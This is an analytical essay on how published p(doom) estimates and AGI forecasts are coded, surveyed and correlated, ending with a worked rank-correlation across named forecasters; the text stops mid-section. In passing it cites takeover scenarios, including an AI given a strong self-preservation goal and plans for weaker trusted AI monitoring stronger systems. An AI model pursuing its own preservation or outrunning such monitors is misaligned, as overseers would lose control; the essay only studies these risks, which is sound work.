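Holden Karnofsky, the former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10–90%. The entry is based on an August 2022 passage about a "nearcast", a scenario in which somebody develops transformative AI soon, in a world much like today's. Karnofsky wrote that he didn't have "much sympathy" for anybody who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario under 10% or over 90%, but he gave no estimate of his own there.

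Karnofsky's remark is about overconfidence. He could have made it whether his own estimate was 15% or 85%, and he didn't give the midpoint of 50%. The entry also omits his condition that transformative AI arrives soon, and he was talking about takeover, not extinction.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has the same entry for a different reason. According to If Anyone Builds It, an interviewer guessed that the interviewer's own p(doom) was more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too." Leike was at least talking about his own estimate, but the interviewer supplied the numbers, and Leike might also have agreed to 20–80%.

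Identical ranges can also differ in meaning. Shane Legg's 5–50% expressed uncertainty about one event, human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 5–50% depends on the definition of doom, and counts every scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. The midpoint is therefore a rough summary of what Legg believed, but in Aaronson's case it isn't the probability of doom under any particular definition.

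A range can also combine statements from different years. The table dates Dario Amodei's 10–25% to September 2025, but that range comes from October 2023, and in September 2025 he told Axios 25%. A compiler who takes the midpoint gets 17.5%, although Amodei's latest figure was 25%.

Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both appear as ">0%". Altman called the risk big enough to take seriously, and Hassabis said it was worth researching really carefully. Shendruk also lists Altman at ">0%", in a table headed "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)". The entry is true but carries little information, since it would be equally true of Hinton, or of Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and above. The footnotes are more informative than the number, because "big enough to take seriously" at least rules out one in a billion.

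Even an entry of about zero needs an explanatory note. The software engineer Grady Booch's "c. 0%" comes from his comparing the probability of doom to the chance that all the oxygen in his room moves to one corner and suffocates him. That leaves little doubt about how small a number he means, but nobody can tell whether Altman's is closer to 1% or to 40%.

### What arrives on an AGI date

Reducing a quotation to a date loses the same kinds of information: what is predicted to arrive, how likely it is to arrive by then, and who is making the prediction. Jessica Taylor's 2025 collection preserves the quotations and has examples of each.

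Anthropic expects "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. This means AI with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, but Anthropic also describes it as reasoning through tasks that last "hours, days, or even weeks". As one of jessicata's readers pointed out, discoveries that win Nobel Prizes take years, so Anthropic was predicting less capable AI than the comparison with prize winners suggests. Because the prediction is a company's, a compiler who wanted a date to pair with Amodei's p(doom) would do better to use his own prediction that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is "quite likely" within two to three years. jessicata lists the company's prediction under 2027 and Amodei's under 2028.

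The first forecast in *AI 2027* was for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AGI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast's rough median was 2028. A superhuman coder could still be bad at law, teaching or running a shop, so this is a milestone on the way to AGI. Later in 2025, co-author Eli Lifland ran a forecasting model with every setting at his median value. It gave May 2031 for an automated coder, March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher and July 2034 for superintelligence. Lifland's recorded AGI date can therefore vary by more than three years depending on which milestone a compiler counts as AGI.

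Nikola Jurkovic's forecast is easier to use because it specifies both the ability and the probability. His median for AI that is better than humans at more than 95% of current intellectual labour is the end of 2029. That is close to what most people mean by AGI, and his date for the automation of AI research is one year earlier. The journalist Kevin Roose predicted that one or more companies would *claim* to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. He added that his broader point about very powerful AI would be true, but he gave those years for the companies' claims. His p(doom) of 5–15% is in the encyclopedia table, so a careless compiler could pair it with those years as if they were his forecast for AGI itself.

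Andrew Critch gives a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, so his median must be earlier. By AGI he means AI that can replace humans, for less money, in a majority of jobs, with the jobs weighted by how much power they carry. Legg, in the same collection, gives AGI a 50% chance within three years, so 2028 is his median. A compiler who enters 2028 for both makes it look as if they expect AGI at the same time. The economist Ege Erdil's entry has the opposite problem. He is listed under 2035, but he gave the full automation of remote work only about a 30% chance by then, so his median must be later.

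Altman said that AGI would "probably" arrive "during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. "Probably" means more than 50%, so his median is no later than that and could be much earlier. jessicata lists the quotation under 2029, but the term covers less than three weeks of that year. Using the end of 2028 as an upper limit for his median would be closer to what he said.

Unlike people who give only a p(doom), Altman and Hassabis have both given a usable date, but a p(doom) of ">0%" can't be paired with it. Hassabis said that AI able to invent its own scientific hypotheses, as Einstein did with relativity, was probably three to five years away.

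### How far wording alone can move a date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Two of the survey's questions seem to describe nearly the same event. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

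| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What machines can do | every task | every occupation |
| People who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

The medians are 69 years apart. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation of occupations should come before machines can do every task or at about the same time. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't specific to one sample.

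Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions get different dates. Only the question about machine intelligence told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which might make its dates a little earlier. Before answering the question about labour, people had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

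The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the participants gave years for fixed probabilities, as Legg did in 2011, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 for people who gave probabilities. An interviewer who asks "When do you expect AGI?" may therefore get an earlier date than one who asks "How likely is AGI by 2035?"

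Risk estimates also depended on the question, though less strongly. Grace and colleagues found that 38% to 51% of participants, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% risk that advanced AI would turn out as badly as extinction.

Public forecasters probably don't expect a 69-year gap between milestones. Many of them have spent years thinking about these definitions, while survey participants were answering a long questionnaire. Lifland's three-year gap may be more typical of public forecasters. But most of the dates in Taylor's collection fall between 2026 and 2030, so three years is enough to move a forecaster from one end of the list to the other.

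### Rules for coding

A coding rule is a stated rule for turning a quotation into a number. Only 16 of the 39 entries in the encyclopedia table are single numbers. Another 14 contain ranges, and nine are one-sided, such as ">80%" or "<1%". Anyone who wants to calculate with the table has to decide what to do with those 23, and the decisions are easier to check if the compiler writes them down. A workable set might be:

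- Copy the quotation into one column and put the number in another.
- Give the outcome, the condition and the period a column each, and write "not stated" where the speaker didn't say.
- Enter a range as its midpoint, but keep both ends.
- Enter a one-sided figure at its bound, so that ">80%" becomes 80%, and mark it as a bound.
- Where a speaker gives both an independent impression and a considered view, keep both, and use the same kind for everyone as far as possible.
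- Exclude statements that contain no estimate, such as ">0%", and remarks about what other people may reasonably believe.
- Enter an AGI date only if it is a median, and record the milestone. Keep 30% and 75% dates in a separate column with their probabilities.

The midpoint of a range can depend on the averaging method. The arithmetic midpoint of 5% and 50% is 27.5%. But a five-point increase doubles a 5% risk and raises a 45% risk by only about a ninth, so some forecasters use the geometric mean of the odds instead. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 1/19 for 5% and 1 for 50%. The square root of their product is about 0.23, which corresponds to a probability of about 19%. For a range of 10–90%, both methods give 50%.

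Converting one-sided figures to single numbers can produce nonsensical results. Recording Altman's ">0%" as 0% puts him level with the investor Marc Andreessen, who said 0%, while recording it as 50%, the midpoint between 0% and 100%, puts him level with Irving. Bounds further from zero cause less distortion, especially in a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the figures. Dan Hendrycks at ">80%" certainly ranks above Krueger at 75%, but may or may not rank above Critch at 85%.

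Reasonable rules can still lead to different rankings. Christiano, Hinton and Legg all gave more than one number, and the order of the three depends on which numbers a compiler uses:

| Rules | Christiano | Hinton | Legg | Most to least worried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadest outcome, independent impression, midpoint | 46% | above 50% | 27.5% | Hinton, Christiano, Legg |
| Narrowest outcome, considered view, midpoint | 20% | 15% | 27.5% | Legg, Christiano, Hinton |
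| Narrowest outcome, considered view, low end of range | 20% | 10% | 5% | Christiano, Hinton, Legg |

The second row reverses the order of the first, and each man ranks first once. A compiler could defend any of the three sets of rules, so it is best to choose the rules before looking at the AGI dates. It is also best to repeat the calculation under other rules, because a correlation that changes sign with the coding is weak evidence.

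### The case against using p(doom) at all

Some people conclude that no coding rule can make the figure useful. King calls the term p(doom) "actively harmful", partly because it is ambiguous and partly because of how it affects listeners. He argues that most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of AI killing everyone strange, so hearing the two together makes them reject both. Campaigners on climate change and nuclear war made plenty of probability estimates but mostly kept them in academic work. King also thinks that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal membership in a subculture. He recommends describing the exact event to people who understand probability, and using ordinary phrases such as "It's risky" with everyone else.

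King's point about membership matters to both campaigners and compilers, because a number someone gives to fit in is poor evidence of what they believe. His argument about persuasion matters more to campaigners.

Yudkowsky and Soares object for a different reason. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they call it "defeatist" to give a single probability rather than a separate one for each way society might respond. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if most people mean it won't but everyone hears that it can't, the statements could help cause a preventable disaster. They also compare the way people in Silicon Valley exchange these numbers to trading baseball cards. Yet they list several researchers' figures on the same page and advise readers to take them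 as a sign of a real emergency.

Compilers could address this complaint by adding a column for a second estimate, but most people in the lists have published only one number. Christiano, an exception, gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, and about 50% if nobody tries to prevent it.

Yudkowsky's doubts predate the current lists. In 2008 he advised against using non-numerical methods to produce what look like numerical probabilities, and wrote that "Numbers should come from numbers." The encyclopedia table lists him at ">95%". In the LessWrong thread *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one participant defends his distrust with an analogy. Two people at a party each have a set of numbers in mind and tell each other only the average. Both say "seven" and assume they agree, though their sets may have nothing in common. Before they spoke, they at least knew that they didn't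 know each other's numbers.

The thread also discusses possible replacements. One is to ask for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction, but people would have to agree on whose policy it was, and their answers would still depend on how they expect AI to develop. Another is to ask how likely doom is if somebody builds superintelligence soon with present techniques. One critic objects that people would quote the answer as a forecast of what will happen, which is how Karnofsky's nearcast is presented in the table. The same critic thinks "What's your P(AI takeover)" is a perfectly reasonable question. It specifies the outcome, which removes one large source of confusion, but does not specify a time period.

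Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on *Doom Debates* for a p(doom), accepts much of the criticism but still defends the question. Arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time, he says, if everyone's answer fell between 10% and 90%, but more than a third of his guests either give answers far outside that range or dispute the use of probabilities at all. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark gave more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. Shapira thought this difference explained most of their disagreement about policy. He estimates that the question yields about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

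Any sensible rule that codes people into two groups will separate Tegmark from Ball, but it can't rank Christiano, Hinton and Legg. Many of the people in the lists are in the middle with those three.

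## Why the two figures might move together

People who expect AGI sooner might give a higher p(doom) because of how they calculate it, or because they think the world will have less time to prepare. Another belief might also affect both estimates, or people might adopt both from those around them. These explanations predict a correlation in different places, and some people have reasons to expect the opposite relationship.

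### Arithmetic

An unconditional p(doom) is the chance of AGI multiplied by the chance of doom given AGI, so predicting an earlier AGI date raises it. Suppose two people both put the chance of doom given AGI at 20%, but one gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 and the other gives it 30%. Their unconditional estimates for 2050 are 18% and 6%, even though they agree about how dangerous AGI is.

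The gap is smaller for later deadlines. For 2100, the same two people might give AGI a 99% and an 80% chance of arriving by then, and so report risks of 19.8% and 16%. If arithmetic were the only link between date and risk, the correlation would be strong for near deadlines, weak for distant ones and zero for conditional estimates.

Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of about 20% is a product of this kind. Besides the two known inputs, 50% for human-level AI within a decade and more than 50% for large-scale harm after that, there must be a factor that lowered the total, and it was probably defence. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written the same year, asks experts to estimate four probabilities, assuming no major change in regulation:

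- *A*: within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: given *A*, someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: given *A*, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- *D*: even if *B* or *C* happens, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

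The risk is then approximately

P(*A*) × [1 − (1 − P(*B*)) × (1 − P(*C*))] × (1 − P(*D*))

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens. If each has a 30% chance, the factor is 51%, so it can be "more than 50%" even if neither is likely. If *A* and the middle factor are both 50%, a total of 20% means defences work 20% of the time. With the middle factor at 80% instead, the same total means they work half the time.

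Whatever the combination, dividing 20% by the 50% chance of *A* gives a 40% chance of catastrophe if the AI arrives within the decade, twice the figure in the lists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the 20% without its inputs, so readers can't tell how much of the figure depends on timing.

Bengio's change of mind suggests that predicted dates can greatly affect risk estimates. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten his estimate of the time until superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, which he gave as a 95% confidence interval. If the earlier range was also a 95% interval, with the remaining 5% split equally between earlier and later dates, he would have put the chance of superhuman AI within ten years at no more than 2.5%. Multiplying that by the same 40% gives at most 1%, so the change in dates alone could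 have raised his ten-year risk estimate from 1% to 20%.

Arithmetic does not link the two figures when a p(doom) has no deadline. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives both figures in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His p(doom) is 20%. He also sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI becomes impossible to stop. Multiplying 20% by the 60% chance of no such pause would give 12%, but Alexander stays at 20%. One reason is that "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay," and he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger.

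### Time to prepare

A later date could also make AGI itself safer. Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument to Paul Christiano in 2022, when Christiano gave a 15% chance of a "singularity", or runaway technological progress, by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Christiano asked whether shorter timelines should change his other views. Kokotajlo replied that someone who put the chance by 2030 at 50% should expect faster progress at the critical moment, less competent governments, fewer useful warnings and a significantly higher p(doom). He thought Christiano was imagining a future in which humans would still be in control in 2035, after 13 more years of safety research and with ten times as many brilliant, experienced researchers. Kokotajlo gave that future a better than even chance of turning out well, but he didn't expect it to happen.

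In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese estimated how much delaying superintelligence would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. He thought the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022 might be 90% or more if nobody had done any work on alignment (giving AI goals compatible with human ones). Toby Ord's estimate for the whole century, which assumes a serious effort to reduce the risk, was 10%. McAleese settled on 50% for a superintelligence built in 2022 and guessed that each further year of research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point, so that solving the problem would take about 50 years.

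Under that model, someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 should give a conditional estimate of 42%, and someone who expects it in 2050 should give 22%. Unlike the people in the arithmetic example, who agreed about the danger of AGI, these two disagree about how dangerous it will be when it arrives.

McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and the steady decline is the weakest part. He expects research to become more useful as superintelligence approaches, because researchers can then study systems that more closely resemble the dangerous ones. If most of the useful work happens in the last few years before superintelligence, whenever it arrives, an extra decade at the start might lower the risk by much less than ten percentage points.

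Other estimates suggest that effort matters as much as the date. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of extensive safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These figures don't show how much each extra year lowers the risk, because political will also differs between the scenarios. Alexander sees a 20-point difference in p(doom) between a very good alignment team with years to work and a mediocre one rushed by its company. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Kokotajlo regards his own later dates as a narrow window for action, with the central problem still unsolved. This argument gives no reason to expect a lower risk if people waste the extra years.

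Delay may also bring new dangers, though many would not affect a p(doom) for AI. McAleese estimates that the yearly risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats is 0.003%, about 300 times less than the yearly gain from alignment research. New technologies pose a larger risk. Using Ord's figures, he puts the existential risk this century from engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers at about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence might prevent such disasters, so delaying it would leave humanity exposed for longer.

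Alexander invented some numbers for this trade-off. He gives humanity a 5% chance each of destroying itself with bioweapons, with nuclear weapons and through social decline during a 30-year pause. If these risks are independent, they combine to about 14%, which is not far below his p(doom). He still thinks the 30-year pause would probably be worth it, and he considers a pause of about five years an easy choice.

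A more direct objection is that cheap hardware could make AI itself more dangerous. If computers keep improving while nobody builds superintelligence, many more organisations will eventually be able to afford to build it, including small ones with no safety staff. McAleese thinks this would make races between developers worse and coordination harder. For someone who gives this enough weight, a later date could mean a higher p(doom).

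### A belief behind both figures

Someone can expect AGI early and fear it greatly without thinking that the early date makes it more dangerous. Both views may come from a belief that AI will soon speed up AI research. Alexander treats this possibility as a reason to expect AGI earlier, with shorter gaps between AGI and AI that is smarter than the top human geniuses, and between AGI and full superintelligence. He also hopes that AI will solve alignment, but this requires an AI that can solve it to arrive before one that could overpower humanity. Faster AI progress may leave less time between the two.

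Someone who doubts AI's power would estimate both a lower risk of doom and a lower chance of early AGI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that if each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow, AGI will come later and progress after it will also be slower. Forethought considers slower progress safer because people plan to use trusted, weaker AI systems to monitor and restrain stronger ones, and this works less well when the stronger systems are improving rapidly.

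This explanation and the one about preparation have different implications if a treaty or a shortage of chips delayed AGI by ten years. If a later date is safer because it allows more preparation, the delay should reduce p(doom). If AGI would be both late and safe because progress is slow, the delay by itself would do little to reduce p(doom), since progress could still be explosive once it resumed. Discovering that AI is harder to improve than people thought should reduce p(doom) under either explanation.

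*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey by Severin Field, provides some evidence for a shared belief. The table shows the average agreement of two of his groups, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 |
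| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 |

The safety researchers had more faith in current methods and were more worried about the results. But agreeing with the first statement requires an opinion about both how far away AGI is and whether to worry about it, so agreement would probably be related to p(doom) even if AGI dates were not. Safety researchers also made up only 9% of the sample, and most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge. They might have similar views because they had considered the same arguments or spent time with the same people.

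The shared cause could also be emotional, like the general gloom that Jeffrey Heninger suspected. In an online discussion about the chance of AGI in 2026, one participant gave at most a 10% chance to AGI that year and at most a 10% chance to doom given AGI, and said they might go "fairly crazy" if they earnestly believed otherwise. Another participant suspected them of keeping both estimates low to avoid distress. The first denied this and said they had reasoned mostly from base rates and current AI systems.

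### Figures borrowed from a circle

Few people have time to make their own forecast of AGI, so many adopt somebody else's. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke asks people who give a forecast such as "median 2040" to say whose opinion they are relying on, and suspects that discussions of p(doom) would benefit from the same habit. In his survey about deference, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum most often named themselves and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Thinking for oneself may be less common than those answers suggest. One person who discussed the results said that even when they thought they had their own view, it came largely from dates they had heard from Cotra and Kokotajlo.

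Alexander is unusually open about such influences. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on dates, and that he prefers Eli Lifland's later estimates to Kokotajlo's partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons", meaning he gives weight to what other people think. He also admits that he may be too attached to a p(doom) of 20% because it doesn't sound too high or too low.

Social circles can also make it hard for people to change their minds. One critic of the effective altruism movement, who gives AGI less than a 1 in 10,000 chance by the end of 2035, suggests that abandoning a belief in imminent doom might mean finding new friends, a new community and a new sense of identity. The same could be true for someone whose friends all laugh at the idea of AGI.

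If people take both figures from their circle, the two can be strongly correlated even though nobody's date affects their p(doom). For example, two circles of four people could each have the same ranks as the invented example with a correlation of 0, so that dates and risks are unrelated within each circle. If everyone in one circle expects AGI earlier, and gives a higher p(doom), than anyone in the other, the rank correlation across all eight people is −0.76.

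One can check for this by calculating the correlation within each circle as well as across the whole list. If it disappears within circles, the overall correlation mostly reflects the difference between them. That still wouldn't explain why the circles differ, since people who already agree about AI tend to seek each other out.

### Reasons for the opposite correlation

Some people who expect AGI soon are building it and think they can manage the risks. Others expect it later but consider alignment close to hopeless. Suppose a builder sees a 98% chance of AGI by 2060 and a 5% chance of doom if it arrives, while a pessimist puts those chances at 60% and 95%. Their unconditional estimates of doom are about 5% and 57%. The pessimist's estimate is far higher despite the later date, because the two differ much more about the risk from AGI than about whether it will arrive by 2060.

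Field found that experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI soon or as fast as possible, and to think that people overstate the risks. Those who wanted it soon gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the claim that we can always turn off AI systems that misbehave, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. This is only indirect evidence about predictions, because somebody can want AGI next year and expect it in 2060.

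People who expect AGI soon and are building it don't always have a low p(doom), either. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman expected AI to surpass human intelligence by the end of the decade, but he has also called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen even without him. Someone with that belief could think the danger is very high and still see little point in staying out.

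Even someone with no stake in an AI company could have reason to fear later AGI more. If AGI comes soon, it will probably resemble today's language models, which learn from human writing and gain a detailed understanding of human values. Forethought thinks this may make them unusually easy to align, compared with AI trained from scratch on strategy games such as StarCraft. A person who expects language models to stall and a more alien kind of AI to replace them could reasonably give both a late date and a high p(doom). Forethought takes this seriously but still thinks later AGI probably lowers the overall risk of takeover.

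### What a conditional estimate removes

When people give p(doom) on the assumption that somebody builds AGI, they no longer multiply by the chance that it arrives. The other explanations can still apply, because each person will normally imagine AGI arriving around the date they expect. Under McAleese's model, someone who expects AGI in 2030 would still give 42%, and someone who expects it in 2050 would give 22%.

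An interviewer could also ask everyone to assume the same date. If they all assumed superintelligence would arrive in 2035, McAleese's model would give 37% for both people, because they would be assuming the same amount of time to prepare.

| Could this link date and risk? | Unconditional, by a fixed year | If AGI is built | If AGI is built in 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Yes | No | No |
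| Time to prepare | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared belief about progress | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Figures from a circle | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A shared belief about progress would affect the last column less, because a sceptic who imagines AGI in 2035 also has to imagine being wrong about how fast AI improves. They might then expect faster progress afterwards too, and so give a higher p(doom) than they otherwise would.

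A correlation across people can't distinguish these explanations, because each person contributes only one date and one p(doom). A moderate negative correlation could come from any or several of them. A correlation near zero could mean that none of them matters, or that worried people with early dates and confident builders cancel each other out. It would be more informative to ask the same person for p(doom) twice, assuming AGI in 2030 and then in 2045, and to ask whose opinions they had relied on. Christiano asked Kokotajlo a similar question, but Kokotajlo answered only "significantly higher".

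## A calculation from the public record

Anyone can combine two of the public lists to calculate the correlation between p(doom) and predicted AGI date. The example below takes p(doom) from the encyclopedia table of 39 people and AGI dates from jessicata's 2025 collection. It is an original illustration, not a published result, and the correlation depends heavily on a few people and a few coding decisions.

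### Nine pairs

Twelve people are in both lists. The calculation excludes Eliezer Yudkowsky because his entry in the collection is partly a joke. It also excludes Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, for now, because ">0%" isn't an estimate. For the other nine, it uses the midpoint of any probability range and takes the date from the year heading above the quotation.

| Person | p(doom) as listed | Midpoint | AGI date | What the date refers to |
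| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | c. 10–20% | 15% | 2026 | "digital superintelligence", by then "for sure" |
| Emad Mostaque | 50% | 50% | 2026 | AI probably better at any job done on a screen |
| Kevin Roose | 5–15% | 10% | 2027 | a company claims to have AGI |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | 17.5% | 2028 | "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", quite likely |
| Andrew Critch | 85% | 85% | 2028 | 75% chance of AGI |
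| Shane Legg | c. 5–50% | 27.5% | 2028 | 50% chance of AGI |
| David Krueger | 75% | 75% | 2030 | "the real AI", in about five years |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 70% | 70% | 2031 | median for a typical definition of AGI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70–80% | 75% | 2035 | "strong AGI", far end of 5–10 years |

Only Legg and Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, gave explicit medians. Using only medians would leave two pairs, and two pairs with different values always have a correlation of exactly +1 or −1. So the table also includes any year that might be near a median.

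Amodei's date shows how rough this calculation is. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds that only some of Anthropic's and Amodei's statements sound as if they give the prediction a probability above 50%. His date has been steady, though. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he expected "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields within two years, which again gives 2028.

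Better dates exist for a few people. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks median forecasts from 2023 to April 2026 for researchers who have published at least two precise ones. Only Kokotajlo, Amodei, Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio appear in both that source and the encyclopedia table, so switching to it would improve some pairs without adding many.

Two of the nine also have a p(doom) and an AGI date from the same source. Legg's 5–50% comes from 2011, when his median was already 2028. Critch's *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) gives a 20% chance of AGI in 2025, an 80% chance of AGI before the end of 2029, and an 85% chance that humanity does not survive the transition. Of those 85 points, 35 are for losing control of one of the first AGI systems, and 50 are for a slower process after AGI, in which industries that serve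 machines gradually displace those that keep people alive, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. Most of Critch's p(doom) is therefore for a disaster well after AGI arrives.

### The rank correlation

Rank 1 is the earliest date or the lowest p(doom), and people with equal values each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Musk and Mostaque, for instance, tie for the earliest date, so each gets 1.5.

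| Person | Date rank | Risk rank | Difference | Squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mostaque | 1.5 | 5 | −3.5 | 12.25 |
| Roose | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Amodei | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Critch | 5 | 9 | −4 | 16 |
| Legg | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Krueger | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mowshowitz | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Kokotajlo | 9 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| **Sum (*S*)** | | | | **44** |

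The formula for Spearman's correlation then gives

1 − (6 × 44) / (9 × 80) = 1 − 264/720 ≈ +0.63

This formula is exact only when there are no ties. With ties, the exact method is to calculate the Pearson correlation between the two columns of ranks, which gives +0.62 here. All results below use this method.

Among these nine people, those who expect AGI later tend to give higher p(doom). The correlation is fairly strong, at +0.62, and most readers of the lists expect the opposite. Roose and Musk predict early dates and give fairly low probabilities of doom, while Krueger, Mowshowitz and Kokotajlo predict later dates and give very high ones. Critch and Mostaque fit the pattern least well and account for 28 of the 44 points in *S*.

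### Adding Altman, Hassabis and LeCun

The nine pairs include nobody who expects AGI late and isn't worried about it. The best-known person of that kind is Yann LeCun, whose probability of doom the encyclopedia table lists as under 0.01%. In October 2026 he was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

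LeCun isn't in the 2025 collection, so his date comes from Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns*, from his time at Meta, which gives it as "at least a decade away". On the podcast The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he called the plan of reaching superintelligence by training ever larger language models "complete bullshit". The exact year hardly matters for a rank correlation, because any year after 2031 puts him behind everyone except perhaps Kokotajlo. The words "at least" suggest putting him last.

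Altman and Hassabis have given no number for the risk, but the calculation needs a rank for each of them. Both take the risk seriously, so ranking them above LeCun is reasonable, but ranking them below Roose's 10% is a guess. Altman's date heading is 2029 and Hassabis's is 2030. The 2030 heading is consistent with what Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026, where he gave AGI a 50% chance "within the decade", according to Fortune.

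| Person | Date rank | Risk rank | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | 1.5 | 5 | 12.25 |
| Mostaque | 1.5 | 8 | 42.25 |
| Roose | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Amodei | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Critch | 5 | 12 | 49 |
| Legg | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Altman | 7 | 2.5 | 20.25 |
| Hassabis | 8.5 | 2.5 | 36 |
| Krueger | 8.5 | 10.5 | 4 |
| Mowshowitz | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Kokotajlo | 11 | 10.5 | 0.25 |
| LeCun | 12 | 1 | 121 |
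| **Sum (*S*)** | | | **292** |

The correlation falls from +0.62 to −0.04, which is effectively zero. Putting Kokotajlo last instead of LeCun would make it positive again, at +0.03.

Three people can do this because they all combine a middling or late date with a very low p(doom), which nobody among the original nine did. LeCun ranks first on risk, with the lowest p(doom), and last on date. That is the largest disagreement possible, and he alone accounts for 121 of the 292 points. Adding the three also gives everyone else a higher rank number on risk. Mostaque goes from fifth of nine to eighth of twelve on risk but stays joint first on date, so his squared difference more than triples.

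Adding LeCun alone gives +0.17, and adding only Altman and Hassabis gives +0.26. The coding rules suggested earlier include LeCun, because "under 0.01%" is a real upper limit, but exclude the other two. The result that best fits those rules is therefore +0.17, from ten people.

Even that depends on how many sceptics a compiler finds. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and entrepreneur who isn't in the encyclopedia table, has put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next hundred years at one in ten million. In jessicata's collection, he says that AI able to do any intellectual task is "still decades away or longer". Adding Ng as an eleventh person, with the latest date and the lowest risk estimate, makes the correlation −0.12, so two sceptics are enough to reverse the sign without any contribution from Altman's and Hassabis's figures.

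### Changing the entries

A compiler chooses which figure to use for each person as well as which people to include. Using the upper end of each p(doom) range instead of its midpoint raises Legg from 27.5% to 50% and ties him with Mostaque. This works for the nine, but Altman's and Hassabis's ">0%" has no upper end except 100%. Entering 100% would make them the two most worried people in the table and the correlation +0.26, so the calculation with upper ends leaves them just above LeCun.

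Several dates are also open to correction:

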